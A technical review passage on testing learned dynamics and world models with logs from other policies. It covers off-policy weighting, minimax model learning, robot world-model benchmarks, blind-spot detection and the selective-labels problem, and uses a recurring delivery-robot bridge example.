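Sun and Tang's results also show that choosing a policy by its weighted estimate can favor policies with small effective sample sizes. On the validation data, such policies had estimated values close to 100, the maximum, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size grew. One selected policy scored 96.9 on the test set, above the doctors' 94.1, with an effective sample size of 2.2. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size when choosing policies, though they say they picked the thresholds by hand.

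### Combining several logs

The obvious way to combine logs from different policies, weighting each record by the policy that produced it, can waste most of the data. Suppose a cautious fleet crosses the bridge 10 times in 10,000 episodes and a bolder driver crosses 200 times in 400 episodes. For the always-crossing policy, each of the fleet's crossings gets a weight of 1,000 and each of the driver's gets a weight of 2. The fleet's ten records then dominate the estimate, and the effective sample size is about 11, compared with 200 if the fleet's log were dropped.

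Agarwal and colleagues give a small example of the same effect, with two logging policies and one record from each. Discarding the record from the less suitable policy reduces the variance from 64.27 to 4.27. They recommend treating the logs as a single log from a mixture of the policies, where $\beta$ is the average of the logging probabilities, weighted by log size. On the bridge, each of the 210 crossings then gets a weight of about 50, and the effective sample size is 210.

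They prove that mixture weights never have a higher variance than separate weights when every logging policy has support for the target. Mixture weights are also unbiased under a weaker condition, that each action the target policy might take is taken by at least one logging policy. The robot's own log can therefore go into the pool even though it contains no crossings, as long as another log does. But mixture weights are not always the best choice. In the two-record example, their variance is about 12.4, which is lower than 64.27 but still higher than the variance from discarding a record.

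Kallus and colleagues resolve this by adding a doubly robust correction to the mixture weights. If the reward predictions are correct, this estimate has the lowest variance in a large class that includes all the earlier proposals, and knowing which policy produced each record does not lower that minimum. In the two-record example the variance would be zero, since the situation and action fully determine the reward. If the reward predictions are poor, as is likely in a region that most of the logging policies avoided, the estimate may not have lower variance than the earlier proposals.

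### Worst-case weights

So far the tester has had one target policy in mind. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, handle many at once. They write a model's error in value as a weighted average of one-step errors over the log, and turn this into a loss for a model $P$:

$$L(w,V,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}V(x)-V(s')\Big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ is a candidate density ratio and $V$ a candidate value function. The true model has zero loss for every $w$ and $V$. The method finds each model's largest absolute loss over a class of weights and value functions, then picks the model for which this loss is smallest. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) likewise fits a model against the policy that makes the model's weighted error largest.

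The same loss can be used to test a model. On the bridge, let $V$ be 10 after a safe crossing and −100 after a slip. With all weights equal to 1, the model with a slip probability of 0.10 has a loss of about −0.18. With the weights of the always-crossing policy, its loss is −8.8. A tester could include the weights of every policy someone might plausibly want to run and look for the loss that is largest in absolute value.

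The class of weights has to be limited because a finite log contains noise. If the class allows all the weight to fall on a single record, that record can be one of the slips, and then even the true model appears to be wrong by more than 100. If the class is too narrow, it may omit the policy for which the model is worst. Voloshin and colleagues' guarantee requires the class to contain certain correct combinations of density ratio and value function, and they derive an extra error term for when it does not. They also assume that the log has support.

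In experiments on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method's errors in estimating a policy's value were nearly ten times smaller than those of models fitted by maximum likelihood. A pessimistic planner on a simulated inverted pendulum also used models trained with the method. It performed well with few logged trajectories, while the same planner with models fitted in two other ways did worse than the logging policy.

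A third experiment used a one-dimensional control problem with random noise. All the candidate models were deterministic, so none was fully correct. With few candidates, the method chose the one with the true coefficients. As the researchers added candidates, it switched to models with the wrong coefficients, because these made up for the missing noise and so predicted the target policy's value more accurately. Planning with such a model would have led to a worse policy. A small weighted loss therefore suggests that a model gives roughly the right values for the policies considered, but its next-state probabilities can still be wrong.

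## Experiments that tested models on data from other policies

Engineers usually check a learned model by measuring its error on a held-back part of the log. Those records come from the same policy as the training data, so a model that relies on patterns specific to that policy will still predict them well. Testing on data from another policy can reveal this reliance, and several groups have tried it with simulated robots, real robots and a delivery business.

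### Models that get an action's effect backwards

Chen and colleagues gave a small example in 2022. A ball moves across a plane, and at each step its height $y$ changes by the action $a$ plus some random noise. The logging policy tries to keep the ball near a height of 62.5 by choosing, apart from a little noise,

$$a=\frac{62.5-y}{15}.$$

Rearranging gives $y=62.5-15a$, so along the log the next height is on average

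$$y+a=62.5-14a.$$

A model can fit the log very well by predicting the next height from the action alone, with a coefficient of −14, which reverses the sign of the action's true effect. At a height of 47.5, for instance, the policy chooses an action of 1, and both the true rule and the reversed rule predict a next height of 48.5. For an action of 2 at the same height, the true rule predicts 49.5 and the reversed rule predicts 34.5. Ordinary supervised learning learned the reversed effect.

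Data from a logging policy with a different target can distinguish the true rule from the reversed one. If the policy aims for 72.5, the next height in its log is $72.5-14a$, so the reversed rule is wrong by 10 at every step. In the experiments, the supervised model's error was small only on data from the original policy and grew as the target moved away from 62.5. Adding the second log to the training data can also correct the model, because many linear rules in $y$ and $a$ fit either log by itself, but only the true one fits both.

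Random departures from the policy's usual choice also help if they are large enough. When an action differs from the usual one by $\epsilon$, the reversed rule is wrong by $15\epsilon$. If departures never exceed 0.05, this error is at most 0.75, less than the typical random movement of the ball. Chen and colleagues varied the departures in nine tasks of this kind and measured each model's error over the whole range of actions. When every action departed by up to 1, the supervised model had an error of 5.2, about the same as GALILEO, their method of training a model against the policy for which it does worst. When only one action in twenty departed, and by at most 0.05, the supervised model's error was 37.5 and GALILEO's was 6.2. Weighting records by the inverse of the action's estimated probability reduced the error from 14.3 to 5.5 when departures were rare and no larger than 0.2, but left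 an error of 32 in the hardest task.

The same reversal happened with real data from a food-delivery platform. The platform pays couriers an extra allowance at certain hours, and its human experts raise the allowance when couriers are scarce, so high allowances coincide with low supply in the log. In almost all of the six cities studied, the standard model predicted that a larger allowance would reduce supply. A planner using this model would cancel the allowances, and the platform would then stop collecting the records that could correct the mistake.

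GALILEO predicted that the supply of couriers would rise with the allowance in all six cities. The true response was unknown, so this first check tested only that extra pay did not reduce predicted supply. The researchers then ran a randomised trial in one city. Randomisation acts as a logging policy that ignores the state, which removes the correlation that caused the standard model's errors. The standard model failed to rank cases sensibly by how much an allowance would help. The trial supported GALILEO's ranking, although a good ranking does not show that the predicted effects are the right size.

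The platform also tested a policy planned with GALILEO for 14 days in each city. The share of orders that couriers accepted within five minutes rose by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points relative to the experts' policy. No group received a policy planned with the standard model, so these trials don't compare the two models directly.

### How much errors grow on other policies' data

D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, contains logs of the same simulated robots controlled by policies of different skill. Chen and colleagues trained models on the "medium" logs, which come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. They tested the models on the "expert" logs and on "medium-replay", the data collected while training a policy to the medium level. The table gives the root mean square prediction errors.

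| Robot | Training method | Medium (training data) | Expert | Medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 0.404 | 3.311 | 2.246 |
| HalfCheetah | GALILEO | 0.378 | 2.287 | 1.411 |
| Walker2d | Standard | 0.467 | 1.825 | 1.239 |
| Walker2d | GALILEO | 0.490 | 1.514 | 0.968 |
| Hopper | Standard | 0.034 | 0.464 | 0.574 |
| Hopper | GALILEO | 0.037 | 0.322 | 0.408 |

The standard model's error on expert data was 4 to 14 times its error on the training data. Part of that gap may be ordinary overfitting, since the first column gives errors on the training records rather than on new records from the same policy. But overfitting would not explain why the ranking of methods changed. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the researchers also tried inverse-probability weights and SCIGAN, an adversarial method from causal inference. SCIGAN had the lowest training error of the four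 methods but the highest error on both of the other logs, so choosing by training error would have selected the worst model for predicting what other policies would experience.

GALILEO reduced the errors on other policies' data by 17 to 37 per cent, but they were still at least about twice as large as the errors on the training data. When a planner could exploit the models freely, no model produced a reasonable policy over the standard 1,000 steps. Over 10 to 40 steps, policies planned with GALILEO averaged 51 on a scale where 100 is the best achievable, against 21 for the standard model. On HalfCheetah, every method failed even at these short lengths, including GALILEO despite its lower prediction error on other policies' data, and the robot stood still or went backwards.

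These results come from small networks that received the robot's exact joint positions and speeds. Much recent work uses *world models*, dynamics models that usually predict camera images or a compressed version of them. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on expert data for four tasks and tested them on data from policies with other goals. For Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, they chose new goals for which each position and action was familiar from training but many combinations were rare, the same kind of gap as in the log of heavy loads and wet boards.

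Three models were also trained on the exact state, to separate errors about the dynamics from errors in reading images. On Avoid-T, where the agent only has to move around the block, these models' errors were 1.2 to 1.3 times those on Push-T. On Stack-T, which requires contact with the block, they were 70 to 476 times as large. The factor of 476 is somewhat misleading, because that model's error on Push-T was almost zero. Still, a planner's success rate with this model fell from 93 to 71 per cent. Another exact-state model, trained on inserting a peg, had a success rate of 74 per cent at inserting it and 17 per cent at extracting it.

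For the image-based models, prediction error alone was not enough to detect failures in planning. The error of one such model, LeWorldModel, was only 1.4 times as high on Avoid-T as on Push-T, but its planning success fell from 85 to 27 per cent. When the goals changed in a navigation task, its one-step error hardly changed and its 25-step error fell slightly, yet its planning success dropped from 89 to 81 per cent.

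Nam and colleagues also held the state fixed and varied the action. The model's internal representation changed less in situations where the experts nearly always did the same thing, which suggests that it was partly predicting the experts' habits instead of the effect of the action. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar check that works directly on a log. The tester shuffles the recorded actions among the records and measures how much the prediction error rises. If it barely rises, the model barely uses the actions. The reversed ball model would pass this check because its predictions depend much too strongly on the action.

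### Other policies' errors as a stand-in for the agent's own

A planner searches for policies that its model rates highly, and some of those ratings are high because the model is wrong. Suppose a hundred routes are all worth 5, and the model's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero over all the routes, but the planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which is too high by about 2.5 on average. A log of other people's trips over all the routes would give a fair picture of the model's typical error, but not of its error on the route the planner picks.

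In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) studied *ensembles*, groups of networks trained on the same log from different random starting points. Many pessimistic agents reduce the reward wherever the spread of an ensemble's predictions is large. The researchers compared how well this spread tracks the actual prediction error on two kinds of test data.

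The first experiment tested ensembles trained on one D4RL dataset on the other datasets for the same robot. The second experiment trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty for uncertainty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. It then replayed the imagined states and actions in the real simulator to find out what would actually have happened next.

On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.82 on other policies' data and about 0.61 on the trajectories that exploited the model. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the spread ranked the errors perfectly.) On Hopper, it was 0.79 in both tests. Another warning sign, based on how much the networks disagreed about the likelihood of an outcome, had a correlation of only 0.13 on HalfCheetah, even on other policies' data.

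Testing on other policies' logs can therefore make a warning sign look more reliable than it will be once a planner starts exploiting the model. This did not happen on Hopper, and with only two robots it's hard to say which case is typical. Neither figure predicts how well the warning sign would work for a pessimistic agent, because the exploiting policies had no reason to avoid uncertainty. A pessimistic agent avoids places where its models disagree, so the errors most likely to hurt it are those that all its models share. In the optimistic bridge example, the models nearly agree and are all wrong, so the spread would give almost no warning. Lu and colleagues found that good measures of spread can be small even for data far from the training log. That is reasonable if the model is accurate there, but it means that a small spread does not show that the log covers the place.

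These findings still influence the design of pessimistic agents. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, cite them for the claim that errors away from the data are highly correlated with uncertainty. Their guarantee that the agent does not overestimate its return, apart from a small correction, also requires the true dynamics to be in the ensemble with high probability. They consider this easy to satisfy with enough data coverage and a large initial pool of models. But coverage is missing in regions the logging policy avoided, and training more networks on the same log doesn't add it.

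Hansen and Wang tested three signals for detecting prediction errors in a world model trained on 200 simulated tasks, including the variation among predictions made with different random seeds. All three tracked the actual error over 9,000 held-out clips. The clips came from the same 200 tasks as the training data, so this is an easier test than either of Lu and colleagues'. Pessimistic agents use such signals to avoid uncertain regions, but Hansen and Wang used them to choose where to collect data, running the trajectories rated most doubtful. With as few as 50 trajectories from the simulator, the model adapted to tasks it had never seen. All the experiments were simulated, so trying uncertain actions could not damage a robot.

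### Adding the learner's own data

An agent that runs its learned policy and records the results gets direct evidence of the model errors its planner has exploited. In 2012, Ross and Bagnell compared this approach with fitting a model to a fixed log, using a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. One task was to hover despite strong random forces. The other was the "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a point with its nose towards the centre. The models were linear. In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one step late, which no model based only on the current state could represent.

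They tried three sources of data:

- states and actions along the desired trajectory, with a little random noise added;
- flights by an expert controller;
- flights by the same controller with noise added to its actions.

The experiment compared two methods for each data source. The first fitted a model to a log from that source alone. The second, the paper's iterative method, took half of each round's data from the source and half from flights by the latest learned policy. Both methods used the same total amount of data, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions.

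In each version of the hovering task, the fixed log gave good control with only one of the three data sources. The iterative method eventually gave good control with all three, even with the delay, and hovered better than the expert. It also did better than the fixed log in the funnel with every source.

Abbeel and Ng's older iterative method used the expert's flights only in the first round. It improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further expert data. In the hovering task without delay, each of the 50 rounds added 100 transitions, so by the end 2 per cent of the data came from the expert.

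Ross and Bagnell conclude that their method either finds a good policy or shows that no model in the class fits the combined data well. With a fixed log, by contrast, a model can fit the data well and still produce a bad policy.

"Good" here means nearly as good as any policy that the outside source covers. If that source contains only trips by the long way, the delivery robot can meet this standard and still be wrong about the bridge. The learner's own data help correct errors that lead it to go somewhere, but evidence about places it avoids has to come from the outside source, which supplies the other half of the data.

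The helicopter experiments measured how well the policies flew, not how well the models predicted a separate log, so they give only indirect evidence about using logs as tests. They were also run in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Finding each policy's flaws on a real helicopter would require flying it and risking a crash.

### Robot world models and unfamiliar policies

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested world models of real or realistic robots on data from a range of policies. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) describes the experiment most similar to the D4RL tests. It trained two world models for a real robot arm doing a version of Push-T. Each model learned from the same human demonstrations, plus 200 runs of the robot's own policy. One model's runs came from an early version of the policy, saved after 46 rounds of training, and the other's came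 from the final version, saved after 200 rounds. The early version's behavior was more varied. The experiment tested both models on 100 runs by five versions of the policy saved between those two.

The model trained on the early version's runs predicted the test images better, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.9 decibels, compared with 26.8 for the other model. When the models had to continue from their own predictions, the ratios were 25.2 and 24.1. In both cases, the difference of 1.1 decibels corresponds to roughly a fifth less squared error per pixel. This fits the idea that more varied data make a better model, but the early version also succeeded more often at the task, so variety may not be the only cause. The test policies were also closely related to the ones that supplied the training data, so a policy from another laboratory would be a harder test.

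Most of the other experiments compare success rates instead of images, testing whether a robot policy succeeds as often in the world model as in reality. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their world model ranked policies correctly, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate. *PlayWorld* (2026) tested 18 policies, with 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones for each. Its world model was trained on data from a single policy that played with objects on its own, and its predicted success rates correlated more strongly with the real ones than those of competing models did. Models trained on human play did worst and often produced blurry images. The paper suggests that human play varied in ways that did not match what robot policies do. If so, a varied log of human play may still lack the states and actions that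 matter for a robot. With 20 real trials, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so this test cannot reliably detect small differences between policies.

Predicted and real success rates can also match when the predictions for individual trials are wrong, because an invented success in one trial offsets a missed success in another. *PlayWorld* and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) let each policy act inside the world model. The second paper compared three policies on three tasks, and both world models it tested made the tasks look easier than they were. A planner that relied on them would be too optimistic about all three policies, even if it ranked them correctly.

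Replaying recorded actions is a more direct test of the dynamics, because the policy cannot react to the model's mistakes. *DreamTrue* (2026) replayed 240 action sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks, and people judged from the generated video whether each attempt had succeeded. The baseline model tended to show successes where the robot had failed to grasp the object. The line fitted to its results predicts a success rate of about 9 per cent for a policy that always fails. Further training on what would have happened under different actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The remaining errors nearly cancelled, leaving an average bias of 0.4 points, so comparing only the overall success rates would have revealed almost no error.

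Models can also fail to predict successes that occurred. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed 105 real episodes from seven policies in a new model and a baseline. The paper's percentages imply that only 9 of these episodes were successes. The new model reproduced 3 of them and the baseline none. The average error in the policies' predicted success rates was 4.8 percentage points for the new model and 7.6 for the baseline. Predicting failure every time would have given an average error of 8.6 points and the correct outcome for about 91 per cent of the episodes. With so few successes in the log, a low average error is weak evidence that a model can predict success.

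The test data have to be new to the model. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that a change in training raised the share of failures detected from 53 to 70 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and three-quarters of the way through an episode. The paper notes that these runs were also in the training data, so the result does not show that the model would detect failures in new runs. In another experiment, it reports separate results for the 10 of 30 test pairs that were absent from the extra training data. Developers who pool data from many sources can easily create overlap between training and test data by accident, so anyone who tests a model on a log from elsewhere needs to check for it.

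## Logs and demonstrations that avoid the same places as the agent

The delivery robot avoids the bridge because every model in its set predicts too many slips. A skilled driver may also avoid it, for a good reason or out of habit, and so may last year's software if its engineers tuned it to be safe. A log of a million of their trips can therefore contain no crossings, and such a log cannot test the slip probability that the robot's models predict for the bridge. This is the simplest kind of *shared blind spot*, a model error that the log cannot reveal for the same reason the agent's own data cannot.

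### Ten fleets and one simulator

More logs help only if the policies that produced them choose routes differently. Suppose each of ten delivery fleets has an 80 per cent chance of never crossing the bridge. If the fleets decide independently, the chance that all ten avoid it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, so a tester who collects all ten logs will probably find some crossings. But if all ten companies trained their robots in the same simulator, which had too little friction, then either every fleet avoids the bridge or none does, and the chance of finding no crossings stays at 80 per cent however many logs the tester collects.

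A shared safety rule makes fleets with different training avoid the same places. An insurer might forbid driving on wet bridges, or standard software might reject any route with a predicted slip probability above 0.05. In the software example, the predictions that need testing also determine which routes are driven and logged.

If ten fleets take the long way because their teams all relied on one simulator, their agreement reflects a single prediction that nobody has checked. An engineer who sees their routes might wrongly conclude that ten teams each found the bridge dangerous.

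### Predicting where an agent will err

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained in a simulator that lacks a feature of the real task, and measured how much the results depend on who supplies the data and how. Their example is a self-driving car trained without ambulances. It can't distinguish traffic with an ambulance from traffic without one, so it drives on when it should pull over. They call a state, as the agent perceives it, a *blind spot* if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that state.

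The experiments used two video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle beneath falling fruit. All the fruit in the simulator is good, but in the target version some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns to fly high, but it loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes. The agents cannot perceive the type of fruit or the pipe material.

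An *oracle*, which can perceive the missing feature, gives the agent feedback. Here the oracle was a program that had learned the target game. A strict oracle accepted only the best action. A lenient one tolerated smaller mistakes, and in Catcher it objected only to roughly the worst 5 per cent. The researchers compared several kinds of feedback:

- **Random states.** The oracle judges the agent's action in states drawn at random, or shows its own action there.
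- **Demonstrations.** The oracle plays, and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. In the reviewed version, the oracle then judges whether the agent's action would have been acceptable too.
- **Corrections.** The agent plays, and the oracle stops it before an unacceptable action and names another.

Several real situations can look identical to the agent, so one perceived state may receive contradictory labels. A single reliable "unacceptable" label shows that the state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can fully rule that out. The method first estimates how noisy the labels are and each state's probable true label. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabeled states, repeating the rare blind-spot examples so that the classifier does not learn to label every state safe.

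The table gives the classifier's F1 score in Catcher. This score combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. "Seen" states appeared in the feedback.

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
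| Random states, oracle's action shown | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, not reviewed | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With a lenient oracle, demonstrations were nearly useless. An expert moves away from bad fruit early, so its games contain no states near bad fruit. The agent reaches those states because it has learned to approach all fruit.

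Corrections did much better than demonstrations with the lenient oracle, but no better with the strict one. A strict oracle redirects the agent at its first departure from the best action, so the agent never gets far from the expert's path. Corrections were informative only when the supervisor let the agent stray further before stepping in.

Reviewing the demonstrations made the labels more accurate but the classifier worse. Without a review, every disagreement between the agent and the oracle counts as a possible blind spot. The review correctly rules out disagreements that happen far from danger. The demonstrations contain only disagreements of this kind, so few blind-spot labels remain after the review.

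The researchers then let the agents play the target games and ask the oracle for the best action wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot. In FlappyBird with a lenient oracle, an agent that never asked scored −316, and one that always asked scored about 13. The agent with reviewed demonstrations asked 5 per cent of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. The expert flies low from the start, when the agent's different action is still acceptable, so the review marked those states as safe. The agent then flew high without asking. With unreviewed demonstrations the agent scored −186, and with corrections it scored −125 while asking only 14 per cent of the time. Reviewed demonstrations clearly gave no protection, although the gap between −373 and −316 may be partly luck, since the scores come without margins of error.

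This method is used to find bad actions caused by missing features, so it needs someone to judge actions, while a test of a dynamics model needs only records of what happened next. It can also miss errors like the delivery robot's. A lenient supervisor would accept the long way and never intervene, so the robot's false belief about the bridge would produce no label. But both methods need data from near the danger, and expert demonstrations tend to omit such data.

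### Corrections, near-misses and imperfect drivers

For a dynamics model, the value of a correction depends on when it comes. If the technician takes over before the robot reaches the bridge, the log records a human judgement about crossing but no transitions on the bridge. If the technician lets the robot start across and steadies it when it skids, the log includes those transitions. If fifty crossings produce about ten skids and one slip, the skids give a much more precise estimate of how slippery the surface is. But using skids to predict slips requires a model of how the two are related, and that model may be wrong.

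Corrections also require a supervisor who recognises danger in time. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may be safe from a complicated failure only because they would never stumble on the actions that cause it. The same people might not recognise those actions when an agent takes them. Their demonstrations would be safe, but if they watched the agent and didn't object, that would be weak evidence that its actions are safe.

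Less skilled demonstrators can be more useful. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) relaxed the assumption that the oracle plays perfectly, and the classifier became better at separating safe states from blind spots, which they attribute to more varied labels. They also added a few corrections to the demonstrations to increase the variety, and extended each correction to the states the agent would probably have reached next, so that it could learn about dangerous states without visiting them. This extension depends on predictions of where the agent was heading, so a wrong dynamics model could attach corrections to the wrong states.

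Demonstrators may also have blind spots. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent and a simulated policy standing in for a human, which had different experience. In the driving task, the agent had learned without ambulances and the simulated human without trucks.

The method fits a model of the human's choices to the demonstrations and looks for features that the human uses and the agent ignores. If the two would act differently and such a feature is present, it labels the state as a blind spot of the agent. If the agent's simulator rates the human's predicted action as much worse than the agent's, it labels the state as a blind spot of the human. Two classifiers generalise these labels, and control passes to whichever of the two is less likely to err, human or agent. In both tasks tested, the pair earned almost as much reward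 as they would have with the best possible hand-off, and far more than either alone.

The result depends on the agent and the human having different blind spots. To balance its training data, the method estimates the shares of the real world that are blind spots of the agent, blind spots of the human and safe for both, and requires them to add up to 1. If 20 per cent of the simulator states are blind spots of the human and 20 per cent of the demonstration states are blind spots of the agent, the estimated shares are one-sixth, one-sixth and two-thirds. That leaves nothing for places where both would fail, such as a road with an ambulance next to a truck. The paper acknowledges that it does not handle this case, which matters most when a log comes from drivers who share the agent's habits.

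### A mentor as cautious as the agent

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a built-in source of outside data, because it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. What the agent learns from those steps follows from how it updates its beliefs. After a history $h_{<t}$ of actions $a_k$, observations $o_k$ and rewards $r_k$, the weight of a model $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

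The product includes every step, regardless of who chose the action. If the model class contains the true slip probability, a mentor's crossings of the bridge can therefore correct the robot's estimate of it just as the robot's own crossings would. The agent also keeps beliefs about the mentor's policy, which it updates only on the steps where the mentor acted.

If the mentor never crosses, something else happens. Take any event $E$ that has not yet occurred, such as the first crossing of the bridge. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with it until $E$ occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not occurred, both models give the same probability to everything on record, so

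$$w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t})=c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t}),$$

where $c_E$ is the ratio of their starting weights. A million trips by the long way, by robot or mentor, leave this ratio unchanged. The disaster model stays in the uncertainty set if the set is large enough, and there it gives the first crossing a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter build their main safety theorem on this. If the agent plans against models that hold a share $\beta$ of the total probability, the chance that it ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

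$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The denominator is the starting weight of the disaster model. If that weight is 0.001, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. The theorem requires the class to contain both the truth and the disaster model, and the very large classes used ensure this for a wide range of events. So a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take.

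Avoiding a bridge that the model predicts will collapse protects the agent if the bridge might really collapse. But if the bridge is safe, avoiding it also keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct the model.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking the mentor for help falls to zero over time, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If the mentor always takes the long way, the robot satisfies this guarantee by earning 5 per trip, although crossing would earn 7.8. The robot also wouldn't expect to gain anything by asking, because it has only seen the mentor take the long way.

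The agent would learn more from a less consistent mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 1/2. Because the mentor takes both actions, the agent can compare them. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, and so outperforms the mentor.

### Lenient judges and bolder drivers

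Court records have this kind of gap, because when a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. The same gap appears when lenders turn down applicants or doctors don't order a test. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. A model trained on the defendants who were released may be wrong about those who were not, and nobody can detect these errors from the court's records.

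But some judges are more lenient than others, and their decisions show what happens when people whom a strict judge would have jailed are free. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses these differences in a method called *contraction*, which compares a predictive model with human judges. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and each judge hears 1,000. The most lenient judge releases 900 defendants and a stricter one releases 600. To evaluate the model at the stricter judge's release rate, the tester starts with the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 300 to whom the model assigns the highest risk. The outcomes of the other 600 are on record, so the tester can count how many failed to appear and compare that with the number among the stricter judge's 600.

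Random assignment makes the two judges' caseloads comparable, even though judges notice things that aren't in the case files. The method cannot test release rates higher than the most lenient judge's, because the 100 defendants whom that judge jailed have no recorded outcomes. The calculation has to assume that the model would have jailed them too.

Suppose one driver crosses the bridge only when it is dry, another also when it is damp, and a third also in heavy rain. The third driver's log can test the robot's predictions for heavy rain, which a thousand more logs from the first driver could not do. If nobody crosses on ice, the combined logs cannot test predictions for ice unless the model class links ice to wetter or drier boards. When choosing which logs to buy or request, a tester should therefore consider how much the drivers differ in caution before considering how many trips they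 made.

### World models trained mostly on success

Robot learning has a similar gap on a large scale. People who record demonstrations try to complete the task, and those who compile the datasets often discard failed attempts. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets as heavily biased towards success, with few failures or interactions that miss their target. Developers often train on the same public datasets, so their models may share the resulting errors.

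In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what 12 configurations of world models predict for actions that should fail. They altered successful action sequences in six ways, such as loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and scored how often the predicted video showed a failure. The scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 per cent, so the models' errors are far from identical. After further training on data that the paper describes as success-only, DreamDojo-2B's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14 to 92 per cent, while its score for predicting failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1. A larger version scored 12.8 both before and after the same training, so the training did not always lower the score.

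These scores are valid only if the altered actions would fail when executed. *World Models Dream of Success* applied the same six kinds of alteration and executed the altered sequences in a simulator of household manipulation tasks. Of 1,680 sequences, 1,196 still succeeded, and even at the highest severity only 158 out of 336 failed. The tasks and robots were different, so these results can't be used to correct the *MiraBench* scores, but some of the predictions counted there as false successes may have been correct.

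The verified failures are stronger evidence. One released model, which gives each action sequence a success score, scored 79 per cent of the 484 failed sequences above 0.5. Its average score was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for matching successes, so it hardly distinguished between them. On a real robot arm, a different model, adapted only on successful demonstrations, produced success-like predictions for 65 of 71 verified failures. That count relies on a measure of image similarity that seems to overcount successes. In a separate set of 15 failures, the measure classed 13 of the adapted model's predictions as successes, while a majority of human raters classed 8 that way.

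If the logged action is always the same function of the situation, $a=\pi(x)$, then any predictor $f(x,a)$ fits the log exactly as well as $f(x,\pi(x))$, which does not use the action. A wrong model that ignores the action can therefore fit the log, as could the model of the ball that got the action's effect backwards. A network may still learn a better model from related situations or from its earlier training.

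Some world models can apparently predict failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) presents a world model called Prophet. After fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations from the BRIDGE dataset, Prophet generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target or drifting away after contact. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also shows generated videos in which faulty actions lead to failure. These examples show that world models can predict failures, but not how often they do so when an action really fails.

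Adding failures to the log does not always solve the problem. The official training data for the household tasks already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records. *World Models Dream of Success* compared adding 140 new failures by the robot's own policy with adding 140 constructed failures, each made by keeping a successful demonstration's actions up to a certain moment, altering the rest and executing the result. The rest of the training was matched. The gap between the average scores of successful and failing actions was 0.014 with the policy's own failures and 0.124 with the constructed ones.

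Constructed failures show what a different action does from nearly the same situation, a comparison that a log of consistent experts lacks. But the test failures were constructed the same way, which favours the second method, and the two sets also differed in the kind and timing of the failures. With a larger set of constructed records and longer training, four models still gave high scores to 30 to 43 per cent of the failures. The main model also gave low scores to 38 per cent of the successful sequences, up from 31 per cent with ordinary training.

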